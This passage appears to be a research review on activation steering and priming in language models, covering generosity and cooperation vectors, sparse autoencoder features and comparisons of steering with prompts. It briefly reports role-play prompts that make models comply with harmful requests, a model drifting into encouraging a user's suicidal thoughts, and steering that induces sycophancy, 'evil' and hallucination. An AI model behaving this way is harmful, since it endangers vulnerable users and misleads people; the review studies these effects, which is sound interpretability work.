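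The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find out what the one word had changed. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d has length one, and its strength f is zero or positive. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one activation. The directions are called features. They are often easier to interpret than the whole activation because many respond to a recognisable kind of content. The autoencoders for this model have more than eight million features across its 32 layers.

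To choose among these features, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activation at the last token of the selfish prompt from that of the generous prompt. They scored each feature by the dot product of this difference with the feature's direction. They repeated the procedure with eight variations of the prompts, which changed the sum of money, the wording of the task or the adjectives (for example, "prosocial" and "egoistic"). They considered only features that had one of the 1,000 largest scores in their layer every time, always with the same sign, which guards against features that reflect just one wording. Of these, they kept the 2,048 with the highest average scores.

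They then checked which of these features were active on other tasks. Of the 2,048 features, 328 were relatively more active on reasoning tasks, such as school arithmetic and logic puzzles, and 327 on quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. The other 1,393 fell in between or were rarely active on either kind of task.

Activation patching showed which features mattered. Under the generous prompt, the researchers replaced the strengths of selected features with those from the selfish run.

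| Features replaced | Fall in the average gift |
|---|---|
| 328 reasoning features | $10.30 |
| 327 quick-judgement features | $1.00 |
| Random unclassified features, same number | $0.60 |

The reasoning features alone account for 38% of the $27 difference between the two prompts. Replacing all 655 classified features had nearly the same effect as replacing all 2,048. The random features are a fairly strict control because they too had been selected for distinguishing generous from selfish prompts.

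Features that promote emotional words such as "sad" or "hate" had little effect on the gift. The word "selfish" therefore probably does not affect the gift mainly through mood, although a sad story still could.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 features into a steering vector. They multiplied each feature's direction by the difference in its strength between the two prompts and added the results in each layer. They tested the vector in the Trust Game, where an investor sends part of $100 to another player, the amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. Without a persona or steering, the model sent 16.4% of its money. Adding the vector raised this share to 43.2%, and subtracting the vector lowered the share to 2.8%. The vector also increased contributions to a public good and offers in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both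 with nothing.

### Generosity or a larger number

The vector might partly represent the number the model is about to write. Zhang and colleagues took the activations at the last token before the answer, where information about the answer should be strong. Many of the features they identified promote words like "zero", "split" and "50". The features with the largest effect are also relatively active on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks.

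As a check, the researchers applied the vector to three puzzles with whole-number answers. One asks when a patch of lily pads covered half a lake, given that it doubles every day and covers the whole lake after eight days. Steering barely changed the answers, so the vector does not simply raise every number. But each puzzle has one correct answer and one tempting wrong one, and steering that can change an open choice, such as the size of a gift, may be too weak to switch the model from one answer to the other.

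In every game for which they report these effects, the more generous answer is also the larger number. The same is true of all eight variations they used to select features, where the answer was always the amount for the other player. One result fits a tendency to write larger numbers better than it fits generosity. When the model played the Ultimatum Game as the player who can reject an offer, adding the vector raised the smallest offer it would accept, but a more generous player should accept less, if anything. A concern for equal shares would also explain this result.

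The simplest way to tell a generosity vector from a vector for larger numbers would be to ask the model how many dollars it will keep. The generosity vector should lower this number, while the other should raise it. Sun and Zhang's vector is less open to the objection that it only represents larger numbers, because it comes from written answers to moral dilemmas. In one of their games, players take fish from a shared lake, so the considerate choice is also the smaller number. However, the only games for which they report steering's effect on the model's own choices as amounts are those where a generous player gives a larger sum.

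### Generous words and generous acts

Sun and Zhang's altruism vector changed both the model's choices and the reasons it gave, but not always to the same extent. As the average gift rose from $15 to $55, the model's vocabulary also changed. At m = 3, where gifts were largest, the model used the word "kind" about once per answer, compared with hardly ever without steering. At m = −3, it used "utility" 1.5 times per answer, up from 0.2.

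In another game, the model has caused the other player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. Between m = 0 and m = 5, the altruism rating of its answers tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%.

Sun and Zhang tested a vector for forgiveness in Trust Games where the other player had previously returned nothing. As the dose increased, the model's answers sounded more forgiving, but it sent less money. It wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent about $30 as a cautious first step. Someone judging the vector by tone alone would have concluded that it increased trust. A projection averaged over the answer could mislead in the same way, because it may reflect the forgiving words rather than the amount sent.

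The researchers also made separate vectors for what the model expects of others. They changed the question from how much the model would give to how much the other player would give it. The vector for expected altruism changed these predictions more than the vector for the model's own altruism did. A prime that works through expectations might therefore register more on the expectation vector than on the altruism vector. The evidence for separate representations is incomplete because it covers only predictions, and not whether the altruism vector changes the model's own gifts more than the expectation vector does.

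### A cooperation vector and the word "cooperate"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, set the projection onto a cooperation vector to chosen values at a single token and layer of Llama 3 8B while the model played a prisoner's dilemma. As they raised the value from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 92.5%, and the model's text remained fluent. This control is unusually precise, though the values may be outside the projection's natural range.

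It is doubtful that the vector represents cooperation. The researchers repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts and got three vectors that were almost identical to one another but at right angles to the original. Setting the projection onto any of the new vectors to 30 never raised the probability of cooperating above 51%. The extraction method therefore does not reliably find the direction that controls whether the model cooperates.

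In the Stag Hunt, two players do best if both hunt the stag, but each can play safe by hunting a hare. Adding the original vector made the model more likely to choose the hare, although a cooperation vector should have made it more likely to choose the stag. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count this as transfer to another game, and it does show that the vector affects more than the word "Defect".

Much of the models' cooperation depended on the names of the options. Three larger models always cooperated when the choices were "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers renamed them "Circle" and "Square" in an otherwise neutral task, cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%, even though the payoffs had the same structure. A priming experiment should therefore also use neutral names to guard against word copying.

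### Is selfishness the reverse of generosity?

Sun and Zhang found that subtracting their generosity vector reduced gifts slightly down to m = −2, but that larger negative values of m increased them again. If generosity had a single direction, subtracting the vector should make a model as selfish as adding it makes the model generous. They suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie on different axes.

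Zhang and colleagues' results show nearly the opposite pattern.

| | Sun and Zhang | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen 2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Usual gift out of $100 | $15 | $46.40 |
| Generous instruction | Clear increase in generosity | Gift rises by $2.70 |
| Selfish instruction | Little change in ratings or projections | Gift falls by $24.30 |
| Adding the vector | Gift rises to as much as $55 | Gift moves towards an equal split |
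| Subtracting the vector | Small fall, then a rise | Gift moves towards zero |

The simplest explanation is that the two models differ in how much they give by default. Qwen already keeps most of the money, so a selfish instruction can change little. Llama already gives almost half, which leaves little room for a generous instruction to increase the amount unless the model gives away more than it keeps. The prompts also differed, since Sun and Zhang asked for a short justification while Zhang and colleagues allowed only a number. Justifying a choice may itself make a model more selfish. Running both prompts on both models would show how much of the difference is due to the prompt.

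Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern for other traits. They had a judge model score each trait from 0 to 100 and called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points with it. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both of their models. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models do not normally show, such as exaggeration and sycophancy. This is partly because a trait that already scores 95 can gain only 5 points. *PERSONA* (2026) also reports this ceiling effect when steering personality traits.

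The choice of scale can change which direction of a vector appears stronger. In Zhang and colleagues' Trust Game, adding the vector raised investment by 26.8 percentage points and subtracting it lowered investment by 13.6, so the generous direction had about twice the effect of the selfish one. In log-odds, the selfish direction had the larger effect, with a change of −1.92 against +1.36. The results differ because investment could not have fallen by more than 16.4 points, while log-odds have no lower limit.

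Lekeas and Stamatopoulos explain Sun and Zhang's result differently. They suggest that adding a vector amplifies a process already running in the model, whereas subtracting it can only suppress that process. Their own data do not support this as a general rule, because steering away from cooperation was much more effective than steering towards it. Adding their cooperation vector at m = 5 raised the probability of cooperating from 39% to 51%, while subtracting it at the same dose lowered the probability to 0.5%.

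A limited range cannot explain why Sun and Zhang's largest negative doses increased gifts. The model may have been breaking down, since its answers also became less coherent at these doses. Breakdown can depend on the direction of steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that text deteriorated faster when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. An experimenter should therefore compare the two directions only at doses where the model still writes normally.

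One could test directly whether generosity and selfishness are opposites by comparing how each instruction changes activations relative to a neutral prompt. If they are opposites, the two changes should have a cosine near −1. However, a neutral prompt that assigns no role would give a misleading result. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for generosity and one for having received a role. The neutral prompt gives (0, 0), the generous role (2, 2) and the selfish role (−2, 2). The two changes have a cosine of 0, so they look unrelated even though they are opposites in generosity. A neutral role, such as "a punctual decision maker", would give (0, 2) and a cosine of −1.

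The same problem may affect Jeong's emotion vectors. No pair of opposite emotions had a negative cosine in any model. The lowest value was 0.18 for loving and hostile and 0.32 for happy and sad. Because Jeong subtracted neutral text from both, each vector contains whatever emotional texts have in common. Jeong also notes that activations in these models tend to point in similar directions whatever the text. In one model, even neutral factual sentences had an average cosine of 0.81. The absence of negative cosines is therefore weak evidence against love and hostility being opposites inside the model.

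### Removing the effect of context

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the shifts they measured along the Assistant Axis affect behaviour. They set a minimum value τ for the projection and corrected the activation h only when it fell below this:

h' = h + max(τ − h·u, 0)u

Here u is the direction of the axis. If τ is 2, a projection of 0.5 rises to 2, while a projection of 3 stays the same. The researchers set τ near the average for the model's normal replies, so the correction mostly undoes a shift instead of pushing the model beyond its usual state.

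The correction reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that tell a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. It did not lower overall performance on four tests of ability. This is evidence that the internal direction is necessary for role instructions to have their effect, but the test did not cover primes. The evidence for ordinary conversation comes from individual cases, including one in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted into encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts and the correction reduced the problem.

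Playing an angel moved a model about as far along the axis from its usual character as playing a demon did, but the demon gave more harmful replies, so the axis does not measure malice. Leaving the normal range seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and the role affects whether it occurs.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) made their vectors from context instead of role instructions. They started with 302 dilemmas in which a character can keep or break a moral rule, then added context that spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, vividly described someone's suffering, or replaced a stranger with a friend or relative. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

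These contexts change the moral situation, unlike the irrelevant stories that Shaw and colleagues used, so they are not strictly primes. Many people would smuggle medicine for their own child but not for a stranger, and they could defend the difference. A vivid description of suffering is the closest to a prime, but it also conveys how serious the harm is.

For each kind of context, Sauter and Schirmer made a vector in Llama 3.1 8B by taking the activation for a dilemma with the context and subtracting the activation for the same dilemma without it. They gave more weight to dilemmas where the context had made rule-breaking more likely, and none to dilemmas where it had not. On 32 new dilemmas, subtracting the vector reduced the effect of the context, and subtracting enough of it reversed the effect. Adding the vector increased the effect. Scores on general tests fell by one to three points.

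The researchers describe this as controlling the model's sensitivity to context, but the vector may simply make rule-breaking more or less likely. The main test can't distinguish the two, because they steered only the dilemmas with context and compared them with unsteered dilemmas without it. Suppose context raises the probability of breaking a rule from 30% to 40%, and subtracting the vector brings it back to 30%. Context would then seem to have no effect. But if subtracting the vector also lowers the probability without context from 30% to 20%, context still adds 10 points and the model is as sensitive as before. Steering the dilemmas without context too would reveal this.

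The same question applies to a generosity vector. If a friendly story makes a model give more, subtracting any vector whose removal makes it less generous could bring the gift back to normal, even if the story acted through a different direction.

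## How much of a prompt's internal effect one direction captures

Subtracting a vector can cancel a story's effect on a gift even if the story never moved activations along that vector, so a more direct test is to record the whole change a prompt makes to a model's activations and calculate how much of it one vector can reproduce. Several recent studies have done this or something close to it, but with instructions or tasks rather than primes in the strict sense, so applying their results to primes is an inference.

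In these studies, adding a constant vector accounts for more of a prompt's internal effect than any other simple operation, but it often misses the part that determines the model's answer.

### Shifts, turns and stretches

Adding a steering vector moves every activation by the same distance in the same direction, but a change of prompt can affect different inputs differently. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and a model reads two stories. When the prompt asks about each story's topic, the activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). When it asks about each story's emotion, they are (2, 1) and (2, −1). The new prompt moves the first activation by (1, 1) and the second by (3, −1). The squared lengths of these changes are 2 and 10, which add up to 12.

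The best constant shift is the average change, (2, 0). It moves the points to (3, 0) and (1, 0), each a squared distance of 2 from its target. The total squared distance falls from 12 to 4, so the shift explains two thirds of the squared change. But the shifted points still differ only in their first number, while the emotion prompt makes them differ only in their second. If later layers get the emotion from the second number, the model will name the same emotion for both stories. A quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) to (0, −1), and adding (2, 0) then puts both points exactly on target.

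Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, made this kind of comparison in six open-weight models, three of which also accept images. One of their datasets has 1,920 short stories covering every combination of eight topics and eight emotions. They ran each story with prompt A, "What topic is this text about?", and again with prompt B, "What emotion does this text express?", and recorded the activation at the last token of the input. They then looked for a single map that turns every A activation x into its B counterpart, trying five kinds of map, each more flexible than the one before. In the table, a and b are the average activations with A and with B.

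| Map | Formula | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | b + (x − a) | Move all points equally |
| Rotation with scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Also turn or reflect the whole set of points, and enlarge or shrink it evenly |
| Axis scaling | b + (x − a)QD | Stretch each number in the list by its own factor after the turn |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Mix the numbers in any linear way, which includes stretching along any direction |
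| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Bend the set of points, using a small neural network g |

The shift adds b − a to every activation, which is the usual difference-in-means recipe for a steering vector. The score for each map is the share of the squared change that it explains:

R² = (E₀ − E) / E₀

E₀ is the total squared distance between the A and B activations, and E is the squared distance that remains after the map. Cheng and Kriegeskorte calculated both on stories not used to fit the map. On average, the shift explained the largest share, especially in early layers. The affine map added the next largest amount, followed by rotation. Axis scaling and the nonlinear map added little.

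The shift does less well at arranging the stories correctly. The topic prompt places two stories about careers close together even if one is joyful and the other sad, while the emotion prompt places joyful stories close together whatever their topic. A shift or an evenly scaled rotation cannot regroup the stories because it keeps all the distances between them in proportion. Axis scaling partly regrouped them. The affine map was the first to come close to the arrangement that prompt B produces, and the nonlinear map was only slightly better.

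To test whether the maps also change behaviour, the researchers ran a model with prompt A, replaced the last input token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. A shift alone could move the answers substantially towards what prompt B asks for, and each more flexible map brought them closer.

In one example, researchers showed a model photographs with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and tried to make it count the people in them instead. Without an intervention, it answered "Paris". With a shift, it answered "two" for nearly every photograph in the published examples, so the number hardly depended on the photograph. With a rotation as well, it gave answers such as "zero", "four" and "five", which mostly matched its answers when the researchers inserted the real activation from the counting prompt.

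A shift worked better when prompt A asked whether there were people in the image. In the examples, the shift then changed each "yes" to a number, and the numbers varied by photograph, but the model still answered "no" when there was nobody to count. Prompt A had presumably already made the model look for people.

This result is encouraging for priming, where only the story before the question changes. However, when both prompts were yes/no questions, such as whether a text expresses joy and whether it expresses sadness, rotation and affine mixing explained more of the change than they did for other pairs. The shift may therefore explain a large share of the change elsewhere partly because the answer format changed too, which would not happen when a story is added before a money game.

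Whether a constant shift is sufficient to reproduce a prime's effect depends partly on whether that effect is the same in every version of the task. If a story makes a model give $20 more to every recipient, a constant shift could reproduce that. If the story makes the model give $40 more to poor recipients and no more to rich ones, adding $20 to every gift matches the average increase but is wrong for both groups. An experimenter who varies the story but not the recipient would miss this error.

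### The limit for a vector from another source

The shift b − a comes from the very prompts whose effect it has to explain. A generosity vector v from other texts can't explain more of the change on the same data. If R² is the share that b − a explains, the most that v can explain, at its best dose, is

R² × cos²(v, b − a)

In the two-point example, the vector (1, 1) is at 45 degrees to the best shift (2, 0), so the squared cosine is ½. The best shift explains ⅔ of the change, so (1, 1) at its best dose explains ⅔ × ½ = ⅓. With more realistic figures, the share is smaller. If the best shift explains 60% of the change and v has a cosine of 0.5 with it, v explains 15%.

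Even if v captures only a small share of a story's effect on the activations, it could still cause the behaviour. Most of that effect may concern sailors, water and the past tense, and the 15% could contain everything that affects the gift. But a small share would be strong evidence that v and the story are not equivalent, because the story would then change many things inside the model that v does not.

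What one can claim for a shift also depends on how well it carries over to new material. In Llama 3 8B, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps using three rewordings of the emotion question, and these worked almost as well as the original map except in the earliest layers. But when they applied a shift fitted on the emotional stories to passages in various writing styles, it captured a markedly smaller share of the prompt's effect in the deeper layers. A vector that matches a prime in one money game may likewise match it less well in another.

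### One direction with a changing dose

Cheng and Kriegeskorte looked at a single token, whereas many steering experiments add the same vector at every token of the answer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does along the whole answer. They let a model write an answer under an instruction, such as one that calls for flattery. They then fed the same answer to the model without the instruction and subtracted the activations at each answer token i:

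Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

Both runs contain the same answer, so the difference can't come from the answer's own words, as it could in Sun and Zhang's measurement.

The instruction does exactly what constant steering does if two assumptions hold. The first is that every Δᵢ lies along one direction z, so Δᵢ = cᵢz. The second is that the change has the same strength and sign at every token, so every cᵢ equals a single number c. The instruction then adds cz at every token.

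The second assumption is clearly false. In flattering answers by Llama 3.2 3B, the change varied sharply in strength between tokens. It was strong at sentence markers and at points where the answer could become more or less flattering, but very weak at many other tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar variation in other models and for other traits.

Suppose an instruction changes five tokens along one direction, with strengths 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The total squared change is 100. The best constant dose is 2, which leaves a squared error of 80, so it explains only 20% of the change even though the direction is exactly right. A dose of 10 matches the third token but also shifts the other four by 10, which leaves a squared error of 400, four times the error without steering.

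To imitate the instruction more closely, Heyman and Vandeputte let the dose depend on the activation:

h' = h + α · λ(h) · z, where λ(h) = max(0, h·w + k)

The experimenter chooses the overall strength α. Training sets the direction z and the parameters w and k, which determine where the vector acts. If h·w + k is negative at a token, λ is zero and the activation is unchanged. In one version, training minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those the instruction produced, using only coherent answers that showed the intended trait.

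They compared this replacement model with constant steering on three traits, evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table gives the average trait score out of 100, with the steering strength set so that the answers were as coherent as those the instruction produced. In every row except the first, training aimed to match the activations that the instruction produced.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
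|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant dose, difference in means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, constant dose, trained | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, varying dose, trained | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant dose, trained | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, varying dose, trained | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The first row is the method behind most vectors for values, including Sun and Zhang's, and it reaches less than half of the instruction's score in every model. When Heyman and Vandeputte accepted a coherence of 80 out of 100, the method's scores rose to 46, 50 and 75. Better training of the same kind of vector adds 14 to 29 points, and varying the dose adds another 9 to 25. So when a standard vector falls short of a prime, the concept's direction may still be the right one, but the vector may estimate it poorly or the dose may be wrong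 at most tokens.

Steering every layer removes most of the gap even with a constant dose. But this no longer tests one direction, because each layer has its own trained vector. Anyone who claims that a prompt "acts along a direction" needs to say which layer they mean.

In Qwen, steering every layer produced more of the trait than the instruction did. This makes the method useful, but it is not evidence that steering is equivalent to the instruction, because an equivalent intervention would produce the same amount of the trait. The replacement model can produce more of the trait than the instruction does because its training examples include only cases where the instruction worked.

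On AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models, the all-layer replacement model scored 0.87 and 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 2. Prompting scored 0.73 and 1.08, and a difference-in-means vector in one layer scored 0.18 and 0.32.

### When one direction is not enough

The results are worse for instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into two sections. Across four models, answers followed the instruction only 11 to 19% of the time with a constant vector in one layer, 55 to 66% with a varying dose, and 62 to 86% with written instructions. The vectors were trained to make the desired answers likely. Training them to match activations instead usually worked less well, and for several types of instruction it barely reduced the error. This suggests that the first assumption fails too, and that one direction per layer cannot represent what these instructions do.

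Part of the problem is that some instructions contain a specific detail. "Include two sections" and "include three sections" are the same type of instruction, and a single vector for that type cannot specify the number. Similarly, in money games, the role instruction "be generous" might act along one direction, but "give $30" also has to supply an amount. A friendly story names no amount, so in this respect it should be easier to imitate with a vector than a format instruction. However, *Steer Like the LLM* limits its method, in its lay summary, to single instructions rather than full system prompts, and a story of several hundred words may be closer to a system prompt in complexity.

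Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely each method reproduces the instruction's internal changes. They divided the size of the remaining difference by the size of the instruction's own change, so a value of 1 is no better than not steering. In Llama 3.2 3B, methods that steer a single layer went above 1 in that layer and fell below 1 in later layers. The later layers seem to have partly corrected an unnatural change and moved its effect to the tokens where the instruction would have produced it. An experimenter comparing a vector with a prime could therefore reach one conclusion at the steered layer and the opposite conclusion ten layers later.

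They judged these numbers against a good standard, the difference between two instructions with the same meaning. From layer 10 onwards, the all-layer replacement model was closer to the original instruction than other wordings of that instruction were. This is the strongest internal match between steering and a prompt in this literature. A similar standard would suit primes, because two stories about sharing will also differ in their internal effects, and a vector need not match one story more closely than the other story does.

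### Function vectors: one task, two kinds of prompt

Even two prompts for the same task can work differently inside a model. Davidson and colleagues used function vectors to show that instructions and demonstrations depend on mostly different attention heads. A function vector is a steering vector that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. Building one takes four steps.

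1. Run the model on prompts that specify the task, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Make uninformative versions of the prompts. For demonstrations, shuffle the answers so that Japan might go with Santiago. For instructions, substitute unrelated text of similar length and probability.
3. While the model reads an uninformative prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
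4. Take the 20 heads with the largest effects over all tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

Unlike a persona vector, a function vector therefore includes only the heads that affect the answer.

Davidson and colleagues added these vectors to activations about a third of the way through each model. When the prompt was only a question, this raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Written instructions gave 83 to 85% in the two main instruction-tuned models. The vectors therefore reproduce some of the instructions' effect but miss a good deal of it. Each kind of vector also worked less well in the other's test. Instruction vectors in particular did badly when the context contained shuffled demonstrations.

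Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes helped as much, so in those cases the second vector may have helped only by making the steering stronger.

The limited overlap in heads is also ambiguous, because different heads can add the same direction to an activation. Instructions and demonstrations work through mostly different heads, but they may still produce the same direction. For the few heads that the two methods share, the average outputs became more alike in later layers, so some convergence is possible.

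Each set of heads also has some effect on the other kind of prompt. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the leading instruction heads had 25% as much effect on demonstration prompts as the leading demonstration heads did. The demonstration heads had 28% as much effect on instruction prompts as the instruction heads did. These shares are nearly equal in this model, but Davidson and colleagues emphasise an asymmetry because the instruction heads' effect on demonstration prompts is about twice as large in absolute terms as the demonstration heads' effect on instruction prompts.

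For values, the result weakens the assumption that a vector built from "be generous" must contain whatever a generous story activates. The two could converge in a later layer, but an experimenter has to compare directions at several layers to check this, because similar behaviour is not enough evidence. Zhou and colleagues induced priming with vectors taken from sentence primes, but this alone does not show that the vectors work the same way as the primes.

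### Exact matches and hidden traces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under practical assumptions, that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation a prompt can produce. A model can accept only a finite number of prompts, so their activations form a finite set of points in a continuous space. If a steering vector shifts one of these points, the result has no realistic chance of landing exactly on another.

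The proof rules out an exact match but not a close one, just as a dart has no chance of hitting one exact mathematical point but may land within a millimetre of it. It does not address how close a prompt can come, which Mishra and colleagues leave for later work. A close match is enough for priming, because two runs that differ by a tiny amount will make the same choice.

Their experiments give less clear evidence about closeness. They gave a small model up to 64 demonstrations of the behaviour that a vector produced. With enough demonstrations, the model began to behave as if steered, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. They conclude that the two methods work differently inside the model, even if both can be described more abstractly as changes to the same belief, as Bigelow and colleagues do.

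The distance covers all dimensions, however, and 64 demonstrations change many things besides the behaviour. Suppose the original activation is (0, 0), the steered one is (1, 0) and the one after the demonstrations is (1, 5). The demonstrations have moved the activation as far along the steering direction as the vector did, yet its distance from the steered activation has grown from 1 to 5. Measuring movement along the steering direction separately from movement in other directions would show whether this happened.

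Steering can also leave traces that do not appear in the text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) made a vector from first-person passages about pleasant and unpleasant states. Without steering, a model wrote short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had it process the same text again, adding the vector only during the passages about one zone. They switched the vector off before asking the model which zone to continue in.

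The words were identical in every condition, but a more positive dose made five of seven models more likely to choose the steered zone. Random directions had much smaller effects. The influence must have passed through the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier tokens and uses when it processes later ones.

A story read before a money game can affect the game only through the same store. Adding a vector at the answer tokens bypasses that store, so it may imitate a prime poorly even if the direction is correct. A closer imitation would add the vector while the model reads a neutral story and stop before the game begins. If the amount the model gives then changed as it does after a friendly story, that would be better evidence than the usual test that the direction is sufficient.

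### Stories compared with role-play

No published study appears to measure how a cooperative story and a matched neutral one change the arrangement of a model's activations before a choice. The closest work is on conversations. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in three model families, behaviour tends to persist over a conversation when successive activations stay similar. The conversations were not controlled primes, so the result does not separate the effect of a particular concept from the effect of any earlier conversation.

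Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers to yes/no questions from false ones. They then placed various texts, including stories, before the questions and measured whether true answers still scored higher along this direction. After a conversation in which the model had apparently spoken as a believer in chakras, the order reversed for questions about chakras, and false answers landed on the "true" side. Scores for answers to general science questions changed little.

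Stories changed the answers far less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed them, and one about a language model with the tested model's name becoming conscious changed them somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models adapt more when the context gives them a role to play than when it is openly fiction.

If this also holds for values, a friendly story will move activations less than "be generous" does, and a vector from role instructions will be too strong a substitute for the story unless the experimenter scales it down. But the evidence comes from two stories, with no neutral story for comparison, and concerns facts rather than generosity or cooperation. The shift was also measured after the answer, so the result does not show that it influenced the model's choice.

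A second finding makes measurements along any fixed direction harder to interpret. The researchers identified a direction for ethical answers in the same way, then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers. Unethical answers then scored higher on the "ethical" direction. The direction may have tracked which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the ethical one. A generosity direction could have the same flaw. A higher projection after a story would then mean only that the generous answer now seems expected.

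Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along one direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A vector that increases a model's gifts after a neutral text may therefore have a different effect after a friendly story, so experimenters should test it in both contexts before treating it as a substitute for the story.

The reversals during conversations were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Most vectors for values come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, where directions may look more stable than in larger models.

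## Combining context and steering in measured doses

If a vector's effect can depend on what a model has read, experimenters need to vary the text and the vector together. Bigelow and colleagues did this in a study posted in November 2025 and published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, varying the number of demonstrations before a question and the strength of a steering vector. A formula with four fitted numbers predicted the models' answers across a wide range of combinations.

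The formula treats context and steering as two influences on a single belief. This is the most fully developed argument that the two methods work in related ways. But the evidence for it is behavioural, and two influences can have additive effects on behaviour even if they act along unrelated directions in the model's activations.

### Context as evidence, steering as a prior

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising a belief when evidence arrives. Suppose the odds that an unknown speaker is a cynic are 1 to 50, and the speaker gives an answer that is three times as likely from a cynic as from anyone else. The odds rise to 3 to 50, and a second such answer raises them to 9 to 50. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

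log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is the "three times as likely" in the example. The belief held before the evidence is the prior.

Many researchers describe in-context learning as inferring what kind of writer produced a text. A language model learns from many kinds of writers, so it has to infer which kind wrote a new text to continue it well. Its predictions should then be a mixture of what each kind would write next, weighted by how well each fits the context. This is a claim about the model's outputs, which could follow the rule even if the model doesn't explicitly calculate the mixture.

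Bigelow and colleagues consider just two possibilities, a concept such as a particular persona, and its absence. They build the formula in four steps.

1. Without examples or steering, the log-odds of the concept are b. For a persona that the model rarely adopts, b is negative.
2. Each demonstration gives the answer that fits the concept. To an ideal observer, independent examples all count equally, so N of them add an amount proportional to N.
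3. Language models gain less and less from further examples. If the nth example counts for A/n^α, the first N together add about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), which we can write as g·N^(1−α). With α = 0.5, 4 examples count as 2 and 100 count as 10.
4. Suppose an activation is a sum of concept directions roughly at right angles to one another, and later layers read the log-odds of the concept as a weighted sum of its entries. Adding m times the concept's direction then raises the log-odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the text.

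Together these give

log-odds = a·m + b + g·N^(1−α)

The term a·m does not depend on the text, so it acts like a change in the prior b. The third step comes from measured learning curves, not from Bayes' rule, which would give the hundredth independent example as much weight as the first. The fourth step relies on the linear representation hypothesis.

The concept becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. If a·m + b is negative, this happens at

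N* = [−(a·m + b)/g]^(1/(1−α))

Take a = 1, b = −4, g = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N* = (4 − m)².

| Steering strength m | Examples needed to reach 50% | Probability with no examples | Probability with 9 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 0 | 16 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 1 | 9 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 12% | 73% |

Raising m from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the log-odds, but this raises the probability by 3 percentage points with no examples and by 23 with nine. An experimenter who looked only at percentages would conclude that examples make the vector stronger, although the two effects just add in log-odds.

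A weak prime, such as a story that adds 0.5 to the log-odds, raises a probability from 1.8% to only 2.9%, but from 50% to 62%. An experimenter could therefore use steering to bring a model close to 50%, where the story's effect is easiest to see.

### How well the formula predicts

Most of the experiments used personality questionnaires. Three covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two covered forms of moral nihilism, such as the belief that life has no meaning. Each had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The demonstrations were questions from the same questionnaire, answered as someone with the trait would. "Yes" was the answer that matched the trait for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that merely favoured "Yes" could not raise the score. The money games lack this safeguard because the generous answer is usually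 the larger number.

The researchers made each vector with the difference-in-means method, using single questions followed by a matching or non-matching answer. They added it at the layer where it worked best. They tested 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, at 33 steering strengths, with 100 random sequences of examples for each combination. The table gives the correlations between the formula's predictions and the models' behaviour.

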